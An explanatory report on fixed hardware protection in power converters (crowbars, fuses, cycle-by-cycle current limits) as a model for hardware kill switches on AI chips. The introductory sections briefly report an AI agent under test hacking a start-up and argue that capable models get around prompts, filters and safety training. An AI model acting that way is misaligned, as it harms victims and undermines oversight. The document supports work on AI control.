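# Fixed hardware protection in power converters as a model for kill switches on AI compute

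## What a protection circuit does and what an AI kill switch would need to do

A power converter, such as a server power supply or an electric motor drive, changes electrical power from one voltage or form to another. Most converters have protection circuits, which limit or cut the output when a current, voltage or temperature gets too high. These circuits act without input from the controller, the chip or program that runs the converter in normal operation.

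A kill switch for AI is any means of stopping an AI system quickly. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for the research centre CSET, groups it with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. Members of the US Congress proposed one in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent under test hacked a technology start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Some engineers want such a switch in hardware, where no program can rewrite it. Power converters have had stops of that kind for decades, and knowing how they work helps in judging whether an AI chip could have one.

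### Voltage, current, power and heat

Voltage is the difference in electric potential between two points, and it drives charge through whatever connects them. Current, measured in amperes, is the rate of that flow. Power, measured in watts, is voltage times current, so 1,000 watts can be delivered as 10 amperes at 100 volts or as 1,000 amperes at one volt. Delivering it at one volt is much harder because a conductor with resistance R turns I²R watts into heat, where I is the current. In the same wire, 100 times the current produces 10,000 times the heat. A chip's voltage must also stay within limits, since too much damages its circuitry and too little stops it switching properly, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry.

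Heat takes time to build up, which gives a protection circuit a deadline. Pfeffer, Flora and Wolff (2016), in *Protection of Hardware*, work one out for particle colliders, whose magnets carry thousands of amperes in superconducting cable. If a spot on the cable loses its superconductivity, it starts to heat like ordinary copper wire, and its temperature rises by

$$\Delta T = \frac{R}{MC}\int I^2\,dt$$

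where R is the resistance of the spot, M its mass and C its specific heat. The cable in a main bending magnet of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) can take 32 million ampere-squared seconds before the spot reaches a damaging 450 kelvin. At 12,000 amperes it accumulates 144 million every second, so most of the current has to be gone within 0.22 seconds. The calculation needs the current and some properties of copper, and nothing else.

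### Why protection sits outside the controller

*Radiation Risks and Mitigation in Electronic Systems* (2016) divides each power converter at the LHC into a controller, the power circuits that produce whatever voltage and current the controller sets, and the sensors that measure the current and send the readings back to the controller. Server power supplies and motor drives have much the same parts. In most modern converters, the controller works by switching transistors on and off many thousands of times a second.

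Engineers avoid relying on the controller for protection, even though it already receives the measurements, because it can crash, contain a programming mistake or react too late. A contributor to *How to disable PWM singal in F28379?*, a thread on an engineering forum, gives the example of a control routine that runs every 100 microseconds. A fault can wreck the hardware between runs. *Over-current and over-voltage protection* (2025), a guide from the laboratory converter maker imperix, lists hardware trips that react within 4 microseconds, the fastest in under one. Fuses and circuit breakers take from a few milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds. imperix considers them effective only against fire, because a fault may destroy the transistors before the fuse or breaker opens.

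The standard warning about programming mistakes is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Leveson's *Safeware* explains that its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, while the Therac-25 left more of that work to software. The Therac-20 also contained the software error behind the deaths at one hospital, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, but its hardware interlocks limited the harm. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) describes one of the eventual fixes, a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software is doing. Thirty years later, Leveson complained in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware backups and often controls the ones that remain.

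A working controller can also receive a bad instruction from outside. Pfeffer and colleagues want the converter to reject or cap any request above its specified maximum current, even one from the collider's own control system. This limit can be applied without a diagnosis of why the request was wrong.

Pfeffer and colleagues hold that redundant protection paths should have no part in common. A shared part can cause a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once. On a magnet supply, they use one current sensor to make the converter bypass itself when the reading crosses a threshold, and a second sensor to open the circuit breaker at a slightly higher threshold.

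### Detector, decision and actuator

Every protection has a detector that measures something, a decision stage that determines whether the measurement calls for action, and an actuator that carries out the action. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls these parts sensors, logic and actuators, while Emerson, which sells shutdown equipment for process plants, calls them a sensor, a logic solver and a final control element. Separating the parts is useful because one can work very well in a protection where another is useless.

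The concentrated beam saturated the Therac-25's radiation detectors, and they indicated a low dose. HSE advises measuring the hazard as directly as possible. Its example is a stirred chemical reactor that may overheat if the stirring stops. A torque sensor will detect the loss of the stirrer's blades, but a shaft speed sensor won't, because the bare shaft keeps turning.

In a converter the decision stage is often a comparator, a small circuit whose output flips when one voltage exceeds another. What matters for safety is who can move the threshold. imperix offers thresholds at three levels:

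- inside the power modules, at the modules' maximum ratings, where the user cannot change them;
- in the controller's hardware, where the user can program them;
- in the application software, as comparisons that the user writes.

The first of these is a fixed limit in the strict sense, because wiring or component values set it and software cannot change it. It is also the crudest, since a threshold that protects the module may trip far too late to protect a weaker cable attached to it. *Auxiliary Functions in Power Converter*, from the control-chip maker Microchip, describes inflexibility as a drawback of hard-wired limits. Sometimes the decision stage is a person, and HSE then assumes that the person will fail to act correctly about one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best.

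Actuators get too little attention, given that HSE says they are often the least reliable part of a trip system. HSE recommends that the trip signal act directly on the final contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch), with no programmable motor controls in between.

### Limiting, tripping and latching

A protection circuit can limit a quantity, holding it at a ceiling while operation continues, or trip, stopping operation once the quantity crosses a threshold. Many converters do both. A common scheme cuts each switching cycle short when the current reaches its ceiling, so the output stays on at the maximum. Renesas, another chip maker, says this can generate excessive heat if the overload persists, and describes two second-level remedies. In hiccup mode the converter shuts down, waits and tries to restart automatically, while in latch-off mode it stays off. Microchip's *Overcurrent Protection*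 shows that limiting and tripping differ little electrically, since the same overcurrent input on one chip can either shorten each cycle or shut the converter down until someone resets it.

A latch is a circuit that stays tripped until someone resets it. HSE wants trips to latch unless the designer can justify a self-reset. On imperix's controllers, a fault blocks the transistors at once, the system logs which channel caused it, and the operator has to acknowledge the fault before switching the output back on. Latching is partly meant to help with diagnosis. Pfeffer and colleagues observe that a trip usually means the protection worked and nothing is broken, but that nobody learns the cause unless the system shows which trip occurred. Latching also makes nuisance trips (trips when nothing dangerous was happening) more disruptive, because a person has to clear each one. Some trips are rougher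 than others. A crowbar, for example, protects the load by short-circuiting the supply.

### Fail-safe design

A fail-safe protection circuit stops the equipment it protects when the circuit loses power or signal. Pfeffer and colleagues use a thermal switch that opens its circuit when it gets too hot, and the supply shuts down whenever it detects an open circuit. So if a technician forgets to reconnect the switch after maintenance, the supply will not start. Huntington and Tu, in *800 VDC Architecture*, apply the same logic to the 800-volt cables that Nvidia plans for its server racks. The switch feeding each cable is open by default and closes only while the connector signals that it is locked in place.

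Stopping a system does not always make it safe. HSE separates passive measures, such as removing power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which need a working supply during the emergency. Even the magnet supplies run their control electronics from a battery-backed source during a blackout, so that the current has a bypass before the breaker opens. A protection system that appears fail-safe in its design also needs testing once installed. Pfeffer and colleagues test each redundant path separately, with the other bypassed, because a working path can mask the failure of the other.

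### From the grid to one volt

An accelerator, in the sense that matters from here on, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as a data-centre GPU. Several converters stand between it and the grid. McDonald (2025), in *Data centers evolve to meet AI's massive power needs*, an article from the chip maker Texas Instruments, gives typical figures for an AI data centre:

| Stage | Voltage | What happens there |
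|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | about 13,000 V | A transformer steps the voltage down |
| Building distribution | 480 V AC | Backup generators take over in a long outage |
| Rack power shelf | 480 V AC to 50 V DC | Typically six supplies share the load, one more than it needs |
| Server tray | 50 V to 12 V | A further converter feeds the boards |
| Beside the accelerator | 12 V to under 1 V | Voltage regulators supply the chip itself |

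Batteries, either in a central backup supply or in the racks, provide power until the generators start. Nvidia's default racks still run on AC power, according to Huntington and Tu, with up to 330 kilowatts per rack; the 800-volt DC version is optional.

The last step is the most extreme. *The Anatomy of AI Power* calculates that a GPU drawing 1,200 watts at 0.7 volts needs nearly 1,700 amperes. Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen (2026), in *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era*, a white paper from Intel's chip-making arm, compare a 1-kilowatt GPU with a 5-kilowatt one on conventional regulators. Resistance in the path between regulator and chip wastes 89 watts in the first case and 2,222 in the second. The loss is twenty-five times greater because the current is five times higher and resistive heating grows with the square of the current (I²R). An accelerator therefore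 needs converter-style protection for ordinary electrical reasons, regardless of what it computes.

A chip's workload is the program and data it is running at a given time. AI workloads usually either train a model or run one. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training runs the program on enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights little by little so that the outputs improve. Running the model, called inference, computes answers to new inputs without changing the weights. A language model computes its answer one word fragment at a time.

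Large training runs draw power in a distinctive pattern. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes thousands of GPUs computing and then exchanging data almost in unison, which can swing a rack between about 30% and 100% of its power within milliseconds. Halting a training run also has a different effect from halting a model that is already in use, because it prevents further changes to the weights. Halting a model in use ends whatever that copy is doing, but the weights remain on disk, and anyone who holds them can start the model again on other chips.

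### What "non-learned" means

A non-learned protection follows a rule that people designed and can inspect, with no trained model in the decision. It can be built in hardware or software. All three of imperix's threshold types are non-learned, including the one in software, but the one inside the power module is the only one that a program cannot change.

A comparator is attractive as a safeguard because it doesn't process text, so no prompt can raise its threshold. Training the model on the chip beside it doesn't alter the comparator either. A safeguard that is itself a trained model lacks this immunity. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) argue from an AI safety perspective that capable models repeatedly get around prompts, filters and safety training, and that an AI agent with broad access to a computer runs in the same software as the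 restrictions on it. They therefore want enforcement below any layer the model can access. Their argument assumes that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the chip or reach the mechanism through software, which a designer would have to achieve and demonstrate.

Safety engineers had reached a similar position about machines under AI control. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers the use of non-AI safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. Mariani's *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2023) allows for a backup that does nothing, a "fail-safe null action". HSE's guidance, which predates modern machine learning, treated a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and in need of its own risk assessment.

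The best-developed version is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as pairing a high-performance controller, which may be learned, with a simple safe controller that can halt the system or fall back on classical control. A monitor switches control between them, so nobody has to prove that the learned controller is correct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the learned part's authority to the conditions under which it is safe. But the engineer has to write a new switching rule for each system, which requires knowing in advance which of the monitor's measurements would indicate danger.

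### What the detector would have to measure

Detecting danger is the easy part for a converter. Too much current is dangerous because it produces heat, and the detector measures current, so at most one formula is needed to calculate the danger from the reading.

The danger of a computation depends on what it does in the world. An accelerator can draw 1,700 amperes while translating a novel or while breaking into a hospital's network, so an ammeter reading may not distinguish the two. By HSE's standard of direct measurement, measuring current is worse than using the shaft-speed sensor, which at least took its reading from the right machine.

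Ma and Forzani treat detection as a separate, unsolved research problem and sketch two approaches. The chip could classify the model's behaviour itself, but this depends on progress in understanding what goes on inside models and might well put a learned component back into the decision. Or the chip could obey a cryptographically verified signal from a trusted outside authority, leaving detection to people or other systems. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever gives the order would need to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to verify the result. The choice of intervention matters because cutting off a data centre is far more disruptive than cutting off one chip.

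A power converter's protection circuit has a detector that measures the hazard directly, a fixed threshold, a separate path and a fail-safe actuator. How much of this design is still worth having on an AI chip, where the detector cannot measure the hazard, and what could be used instead?

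## The crowbar circuit on a DC power supply

A crowbar circuit protects a load from excess voltage by short-circuiting the supply. Dynex (2026), in a design guide for high-power equipment, traces the name to the idea of laying a metal crowbar across the supply's two conductors. The load loses power almost at once, and a fuse or current limit then has to handle the short-circuit current. Schweber (2018), in *Power-supply overvoltage protection, Part 1*, describes crowbars as autonomous hardware "with no related software".

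Designers often fit a crowbar in case the regulator fails. A series regulator is a transistor between a higher input voltage and the output, and it keeps the output steady by dropping the excess voltage. If the transistor fails as a short circuit, the output climbs towards the input voltage. ON Semiconductor's handbook *Thyristor Theory and Design Considerations* (2006) explains that a switching supply with a transformer usually loses voltage when a transistor fails, so it needs a crowbar less. A step-down regulator without a transformer can fail with its output too high. Such regulators often sit beside processors, where a single shorted transistor can put 12 volts on a chip that runs at 1 volt.

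### Detecting the overvoltage

The simplest crowbar, according to *SCR overvoltage crowbar circuit*, consists of a Zener diode, a resistor, a capacitor and a thyristor. The thyristor, or silicon controlled rectifier (SCR), is the switch that makes the short circuit. The Zener diode conducts when the voltage across it reaches a set value, which triggers the thyristor, so the diode serves as both detector and decision stage. A 5-volt supply typically uses a 6.2-volt Zener.

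The trip voltage is higher than the Zener diode's rated voltage. Axotron's *Crowbar circuits* (2008) explains that the supply has to reach the Zener voltage plus the thyristor's trigger voltage, which varies widely with temperature. The diode adds a tolerance of 2 to 5%. If the thyristor needs 1 volt at its trigger terminal, a crowbar with a 6.2-volt Zener trips at about 7.2 volts. ON Semiconductor gives 7 volts as the maximum continuous voltage for 5-volt TTL, an older family of logic chips. The cheapest crowbar may therefore fire only after the load has passed its limit.

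A comparator solves this by comparing a fraction of the supply voltage with a stable reference. onsemi, as ON Semiconductor now calls itself, describes a chip for the purpose, the MC3423, with a 2.6-volt reference. Two resistors, R₁ and R₂, divide the supply voltage before the comparison, and the trip voltage is

$$V_{trip} = 2.6\left(1+\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)$$

With R₂ at 2,700 ohms, the crowbar trips at 6.2 volts if R₁ is about 3,740 ohms. The limit is fixed because changing it means replacing a resistor.

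A comparator also needs power. In its basic circuit, the MC3423 draws power from the supply it protects, so any overvoltage on that supply also powers the detector. *Overvoltage Crowbar Protection Based on Passive Power Supplied Control Unit* (Strossa, Damec and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to grid-connected converters, where a precise crowbar usually needs an auxiliary supply. Dynex likewise recommends a self-contained trigger that needs no input from a controller.

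Some crowbars are less independent. *Programming Overvoltage Protection*, from the manual of a laboratory power supply, lists remote commands that set the trip voltage, switch the protection off and clear a trip, so software can disable the supply's thyristor crowbar. Electronic Design's *Understanding the Pros and Cons of Overvoltage Protection* describes a subtler weakness in supplies whose threshold follows the programmed output, staying perhaps 10% above it. If someone types 25 volts instead of 2.5, the threshold rises too, so the crowbar doesn't trip.

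Where the crowbar measures voltage also matters. In one of Electronic Design's examples, the wires to the load lose 1 volt, so the supply has to produce 6 volts to deliver 5. A crowbar set to 5.5 volts at the supply's terminals then trips even though nothing is wrong. Running separate sense wires to the load removes the error, but these wires often break. The supply then loses its feedback and raises its output, while the crowbar, which reads the same broken wires, detects no overvoltage. This is a common-cause failure, since one fault both causes the overvoltage and prevents the crowbar from detecting it.

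### The delay and the deadline

Supply voltages are noisy, and a brief spike above the threshold may be harmless, so crowbar designers add a delay that lets only a sustained overvoltage trip the circuit. In the MC3423, a small current starts charging a capacitor when the voltage crosses the threshold, and the crowbar fires once the capacitor is full. If the overvoltage ends first, the capacitor empties about ten times faster than it filled, which largely prevents separate spikes from adding up. According to onsemi, the delay can be set from 0.5 microseconds to 1 millisecond.

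Suppose that a failed regulator pushes 20 amperes more than the load draws into a 5-volt supply line, or rail, with a 10,000-microfarad capacitor across it. The voltage rises at

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\frac{I}{C}=\frac{20\ \text{A}}{0.01\ \text{F}}=2{,}000\ \text{V/s}$$

or 2 volts per millisecond. It takes 0.6 milliseconds to reach a trip voltage of 6.2 volts. If damage begins at 7 volts, 0.4 milliseconds remain, and the delay has to fit inside them. The capacitor values below follow from onsemi's formula.

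| Delay | Timing capacitor | Rail voltage when the crowbar fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 µs | none | 6.2 V |
| 0.1 ms | 8 nF | 6.4 V |
| 0.2 ms | 17 nF | 6.6 V |
| 0.4 ms | 33 nF | 7.0 V |
| 1 ms | 83 nF | 8.2 V |

The designer cannot use all of the 0.4 milliseconds for the delay. Axotron expects an error of 1 to 3% from an adjustable reference with good resistors. At 6.2 volts, 3% is 0.19 volts, and the rail rises that much in 0.09 milliseconds. The thyristor also takes some microseconds to respond, so a cautious designer would count on about 0.3 milliseconds.

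Too short a delay causes nuisance trips. A load that suddenly stops drawing current can briefly raise the rail voltage, and *Basic Power Supplies Catalog* adds that a strong static discharge can set off the protection. A 50-microsecond spike above 6.2 volts would fire a crowbar with a 20-microsecond delay, but not one with a 200-microsecond delay. To prevent false shutdowns, the catalogue recommends setting the trip 4%, or at least 2 volts, above the output. On this rail, a 2-volt margin would put the trip at 7 volts, where damage begins.

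If the harmless spikes last longer than 0.3 milliseconds, no delay will work and the designer has to change something else. Doubling the rail capacitance halves the rate of rise, but the thyristor then has to conduct twice the charge. Lowering the threshold gives more time but causes more nuisance trips. onsemi also mentions an arrangement that fires immediately on a large overvoltage and waits only on a small one.

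The 7-volt limit is cautious. ON Semiconductor's engineers found little published data on how long logic chips survive higher voltages, so they measured a typical TTL gate. They concluded that an 18-volt surge had to end within 5 milliseconds, a much looser requirement than the one in the example. A designer without such measurements can rely only on the continuous rating.

### Why the thyristor stays on

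A thyristor consists of alternating layers of silicon that behave like two transistors, each feeding the other's input. Littelfuse's *Fundamental Characteristics of Thyristors* describes how a brief pulse at the trigger terminal, called the gate, turns on the first transistor, whose current turns on the second, whose current keeps the first one on. The thyristor then conducts without the pulse until its current drops below a minimum, the holding current, which Axotron puts at a few tens of milliamperes for many thyristors.

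The thyristor is therefore a latch with no memory chip or program. An ordinary transistor, by contrast, needs continuous drive, and if that drive comes from the rail, the transistor loses it as soon as it shorts the rail. Axotron gives this as the reason thyristors are so common in crowbars. The trigger circuit also can't easily cancel the trip. According to ON Semiconductor, connecting the gate to the cathode, the thyristor's negative terminal, doesn't turn the device off because the gate is too small to divert enough current.

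The thyristor is most at risk in the first microsecond. Conduction starts in a small area near the gate and spreads, so a current that rises too quickly can burn that area. onsemi gives a typical limit of 200 amperes per microsecond for thyristors rated below 50 amperes, provided the trigger pulse is strong and fast. A Zener diode gives a weak pulse when the voltage rises slowly, but in onsemi's tests weak and strong pulses produced almost identical surges, because the inductance of the wiring already limited how fast the current rose. The risk is greater on rails with large ceramic capacitors, which Axotron warns can release current extremely fast. A destroyed thyristor may become a short circuit and continue to protect the load, but designers cannot rely on that.

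### Why the crowbar needs a fuse

Short-circuiting the rail protects the load but doesn't remove the source of the current. On an AC supply, the thyristor can turn off because the current passes through zero every half-cycle. The current from a DC supply doesn't pass through zero, as Dynex notes, so something else has to interrupt it. This is usually a fuse, unless the supply limits its own current to a level the thyristor can carry indefinitely.

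The fuse depends on the crowbar just as much. A fuse melts when too much current flows through it, and a chip receiving 7 volts instead of 5 may not draw enough extra current to melt it. When the crowbar detects the excess voltage, it shorts the supply's output, which draws a large current that the fuse can interrupt.

The difficulty is ensuring that the fuse opens before the thyristor fails. Engineers compare the two by I²t, measured in ampere-squared seconds, which Pfeffer and colleagues also use for magnet cables. Littelfuse's *Fuseology Design Guide* divides a fuse's opening into melting and arcing, the short period when current still crosses the gap as an electric arc. The clearing I²t is the total for both stages. According to Mersen's *Application Information Semiconductor Protection* (2018), this must be lower than the I²t the semiconductor can withstand.

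The 20-ampere example shows how easily a design can break this rule. With a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the crowbar fires at 6.4 volts, when the rail capacitor holds about 0.2 joules. ON Semiconductor estimates the resistance of a typical discharge path at 40 to 70 milliohms, which gives a peak of roughly 90 to 160 amperes and at most 5 ampere-squared seconds. The discharge ends within a few milliseconds, but the failed regulator keeps pushing 20 amperes through the thyristor, adding 400 ampere-squared seconds every second. A 12-ampere thyristor that can withstand 40 ampere-squared seconds would reach its limit in about 0.09 seconds. This figure is rough because the rating applies to pulses of about 8 milliseconds, and some heat escapes over longer periods.

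An ordinary fuse is far slower. Littelfuse's *312/318 Series Lead-Free 3AG, Fast-Acting Fuse* (2025) allows a 10-ampere fuse up to 5 seconds to open at 20 amperes, twice its rating. A 20-ampere fuse must carry that current for at least four hours, so it would not open in time to help. A smaller fuse would open sooner, but it also has to carry the load. Littelfuse's guide recommends running a fuse at no more than 75% of its rating and keeping the I²t of normal start-up surges below 20% of the fuse's melting I²t. Otherwise the fuse will also have nuisance trips.

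Two onsemi documents disagree about what the fuse can do. The application note on the MC3423 agrees with imperix that the fuse is there only to prevent a fire. A fuse fast enough to save the thyristor, yet able to carry the normal load, would be expensive and might not exist. The older handbook, however, matches a fuse to a thyristor for a supply limited to 60 amperes. The capacitor's discharge contributes 2.4 ampere-squared seconds, and 60 amperes for 6 milliseconds contributes 21.6. The total of 24 is within the 34 that the thyristor can withstand in that time.

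The fuse in the handbook's example opens so quickly because it carries 60 amperes, six times its 10-ampere rating. But the load draws 50 amperes, so this fuse can't be in the line to the load. It would have to be in series with the thyristor. Opening there would save the thyristor but also end the short circuit, possibly while the surge was still present. onsemi's warning is the safer guide for the 20-ampere supply. The supply's designer could choose a thyristor that, with a heat sink, carries 20 amperes continuously, so the fuse wouldn't need to open quickly.

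The margins can be much wider in high-power equipment. Dynex describes a crowbar that discharges a 1,400-volt capacitor bank holding 14.7 kilojoules, with a peak current of 50,000 amperes. The thyristor can withstand about 25 times the fuse's melting I²t, which leaves ample room for the arcing that the melting figure excludes. Dynex warns that without enough margin, the thyristor's case may rupture before the fuse opens.

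Repeated trips require a further margin. The handbook's rating of 40 ampere-squared-seconds covers 100 surges over the thyristor's life. For 2,000 surges, the handbook suggests a thyristor that can withstand several times as much. A crowbar prone to nuisance trips will use up its rated number of surges sooner.

### Crowbars on a 1-volt supply

A conducting thyristor still has 1 to 2 volts across it. This does no harm on a 5-volt rail, because the voltage still falls well below normal. On the 1-volt rail of a modern processor, a thyristor may not be able to pull the voltage down even to normal.

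Analog Devices' *Bench Comparison of Two Overvoltage Protection (Crowbar) Methods* compares three crowbar devices on a regulator that converts 38 volts to 1 volt. The engineers shorted the regulator's input to its switching node, imitating a failed transistor, and recorded the output with each device. The detector tripped at 1.1 volts, and its driver responded within 500 nanoseconds. One device was a MOSFET, a transistor that behaves like a very small resistor when on, in this case about 3 milliohms. The other two were thyristors.

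| Crowbar device | Rated voltage across it when on | Highest output voltage |
|---|---|---|
| MOSFET | depends on the current | 1.16 V |
| Littelfuse thyristor | up to 1.6 V | 1.6 V |
| Vishay thyristor | up to 1.15 V | 1.7 V |

Analog Devices puts the absolute maximum for low-voltage logic at 110 to 150% of its normal voltage, or 1.1 to 1.5 volts for the 1-volt logic here. Both thyristors let the output exceed that range. The Littelfuse device held the output at 1.6 volts, matching its rated voltage drop, even after the input supply had fallen almost to zero. The Vishay device had a lower drop but allowed a higher peak, so voltage drop can't fully explain the overshoot. With both thyristors, the output peaked 12 to 14 microseconds after the fault began, which the engineers attribute to slow response.

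Analog Devices sells the regulator, which has a built-in MOSFET driver, and it tested only one MOSFET and two thyristors. Its conclusion about thyristors is still convincing, because their voltage drop comes from the way they conduct. But the MOSFET's peak of 1.16 volts would be too high for a chip at the strict end of the range, and the 1.1-volt trip threshold leaves such a chip no margin.

The MOSFET also lacks the thyristor's built-in latch. It conducts only while its gate is driven, and a 1-volt rail that has just collapsed can't drive it. The driver therefore needs another power source and has to keep the MOSFET on for as long as the danger lasts. In the tested regulator, a second MOSFET disconnects the input, as a fuse does in the older circuit. Because chips now run at lower voltages, a faster circuit with more parts that can fail has replaced the simple latching thyristor.

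### Crowbars that reset themselves

Schweber writes that most crowbars return to normal on their own once the overvoltage has gone. This happens when the current falls below the holding current, for instance after a brief surge on a telephone line. It would not happen in the 20-ampere example, where the failed regulator keeps the thyristor on.

Wind turbines needed a crowbar designed to release quickly. Many turbines have a generator with two sets of windings. The stationary set connects directly to the grid, and the rotating set connects through a converter that handles only about 30% of the turbine's power. A small converter is cheap but easy to overload. When a short circuit on the grid makes the voltage drop, a surge of current from the rotating windings can destroy the converter. The crowbar short-circuits those windings so that the surge bypasses the converter.

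According to Windtech International's *Ingeteam improves DFIG's fault ride through behavior with crowbarless solution*, the converter does not operate while the crowbar is connected, so it can't control how much power the turbine delivers. Pannell (2008), in *Grid Fault Ride Through for Wind Turbine Doubly-Fed Induction Generators*, found that keeping the crowbar closed for long reduces power output and holds down the voltage at the generator's terminals, just when the grid needs support.

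Turbines used to disconnect during such faults. Once wind supplied a large share of the electricity, one short circuit could disconnect many turbines and deprive an already weakened grid of their power. Grid operators now require turbines to stay connected through specified voltage dips. According to Zhou (2021), the turbines must also support the grid's voltage during the fault and quickly return to normal operation. A crowbar that blew a fuse or needed a technician to reset it would break these rules.

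Designers responded with active crowbars, whose switches can turn off on command. Pannell tested one on a 7.5-kilowatt laboratory generator and cut the time the crowbar stayed closed to 11 to 16 milliseconds. The converter regained good control within 45 milliseconds of the start of the fault, and again within 45 milliseconds of its end. A different method, dissipating the surplus energy in a resistor inside the converter, took 100 milliseconds. Commercial turbines are hundreds of times larger than the test generator, but Pannell's analysis of crowbar resistance suggests that the active crowbar would work for them too. Ingeteam, a converter maker, has since introduced a design with no crowbar.

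Automatic reset suits wind turbines because the fault is on the grid and usually clears by itself. In a DC supply whose regulator has failed, a crowbar that reset automatically would expose the load to the same overvoltage again. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which faults will clear by themselves. An active crowbar also needs working control electronics to release at the right moment.

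### A trip without a diagnosis

An overvoltage crowbar responds only to voltage. Keysight's *Overvoltage Protection (OVP) in Power Supplies* lists operator error and failures in the supply or the load among the causes it protects against, and onsemi adds a tool dropped across two supply lines. The circuit can't distinguish these causes, but protection doesn't depend on it, since the same excess voltage damages the chips whatever the cause. Axotron considers it an advantage that a dead supply makes the fault obvious, but an engineer still has to find out why the voltage rose.

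The crowbar protects the equipment but causes an outage. onsemi justifies this by noting that hundreds of dollars' worth of processors and memory may depend on a single supply. On a wind farm, the same trade no longer makes sense because the outage itself endangers the grid.

The detector responds only to voltage, but other signals can also trigger the switch. The MC3423 has a remote input that fires the crowbar even when the voltage is normal, and onsemi suggests using it to shut down several supplies in order. Dynex notes that a crowbar can also discharge a capacitor bank when someone presses an emergency stop. A signal at the remote input can't keep the MC3423 from firing on overvoltage, because the voltage comparator works independently. An AI kill switch could use a similar input to cut a chip's power in response to the sort of outside signal Ma and Forzani suggest.

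## Current and temperature limits inside a switching converter

A crowbar acts once a regulator has failed, but a converter that still works can protect itself more gently by turning off its own transistors earlier than the controller would. The converter beside a processor is usually a step-down, or buck, converter, which contains two transistors and an inductor, a coil that resists changes in current. The high-side transistor connects the inductor to the input, and the current rises. That transistor then turns off and the low-side transistor connects the inductor to ground, so the current falls while still flowing to the load. A capacitor smooths the output. The output voltage is roughly the input voltage multiplied by the fraction of time that the high-side transistor is on. For example, a converter that makes 0.8 volts from 12 keeps that transistor on for about 7% of each cycle.

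### Cutting a pulse short

The current rises at a rate that depends on the voltage across the inductor and on its inductance L. With an inductor of 150 nanohenries, the rate is

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{V_{in}-V_{out}}{L}=\frac{12\ \text{V}-0.8\ \text{V}}{150\ \text{nH}}\approx 75\ \text{A per microsecond}$$

If the high-side transistor stayed on for 10 microseconds, the current would climb by about 750 amperes, so a software loop that checked it only that often would be far too late. The real climb would be steeper. De Stasi (2016) explains in *Know Your Limits*, a Texas Instruments guide, that too much current saturates the inductor's metallic core, after which the inductance drops drastically and the current shoots up.

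A cycle-by-cycle current limit reacts within the pulse, using a sense element, a comparator and a latch. Renesas' *How to Protect Buck Regulators from Overcurrent Damage* lists four commonly used sense elements: a resistor in the current's path, the resistance of the inductor's winding, the resistance of the switching transistor, and a SenseFET. The SenseFET is a small transistor, matched to the main one, that carries a tiny, known fraction of the current. A resistor is simple, but at 50 amperes a single milliohm turns 2.5 watts into heat, while the loss in a SenseFET is negligible.

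At the start of each cycle, a clock pulse turns the high-side transistor on. When the sensed current reaches the threshold, the comparator flips the latch, which turns the transistor off. The next clock pulse clears the latch and turns the transistor back on. At 500,000 cycles a second, the latch holds the transistor off for less than 2 microseconds. In a simulated converter that All About Circuits describes, the comparator's output connects directly to the latch, so turning the transistor off requires no software.

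The comparator also takes time to respond, and a delay of 100 nanoseconds lets the current in the example overshoot by 7.5 amperes. If the inductor saturates at 70 amperes, the threshold can't be higher than about 62 amperes. In the data sheet for its LM25574 converter, Texas Instruments (2007) warns of this overshoot in designs with a small inductance and a high input voltage.

Turning on a transistor also causes a burst of noise that can trip the comparator. The LM5013, another converter from Texas Instruments (2022), therefore ignores the comparator for the first 100 nanoseconds of each pulse. At 500,000 cycles a second, a normal pulse in the example lasts only 133 nanoseconds, so with the same blanking time the limit could act only in the last 33 nanoseconds.

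Cycle-by-cycle limiting needs little extra hardware, partly because it uses the same parts that regulate the output. In the common design that Renesas describes, a signal from the control loop sets how high the current may rise in each pulse, and the protection clamps that signal. The protection is therefore not independent of the regulation, and a current sensor that reads too low would compromise both. Designers of collider magnet supplies avoid this kind of common-cause failure by using a second sensor.

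### Short circuits that defeat the limit

A dead short across the output can push the current past a peak limit even when every part works. Each pulse has a minimum length, typically 100 nanoseconds in De Stasi's example, the LM22670. With 0 volts at the output, a pulse of that length adds 8 amperes in the 12-volt converter. Between pulses, only the voltage drop across the low-side transistor or diode, about 0.5 volts, reduces the current, so it falls slowly, by 6.3 amperes in the remaining 1.9 microseconds of the cycle. The current therefore rises by 1.7 amperes per cycle, even though the comparator ends every pulse as early as it can.

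De Stasi gives the condition for avoiding this runaway as

$$V_{in}\le\frac{V_D}{T_{on}F_S}$$

where V_D is the 0.5-volt drop, T_on the minimum pulse length and F_S the switching frequency. With these figures the input can't safely exceed 10 volts. The LM22670 accepts up to 42, so on detecting a short it slows to about a fifth of its normal frequency, which raises the safe input to 50 volts.

A valley limit solves the same problem by delaying the next pulse until the current has fallen below a threshold. The LM5168E, a small converter from Texas Instruments (2025), uses both methods. When the current passes 0.42 amperes, the chip ends the pulse regardless of the programmed on-time, and it doesn't start another until the current is below 0.34 amperes.

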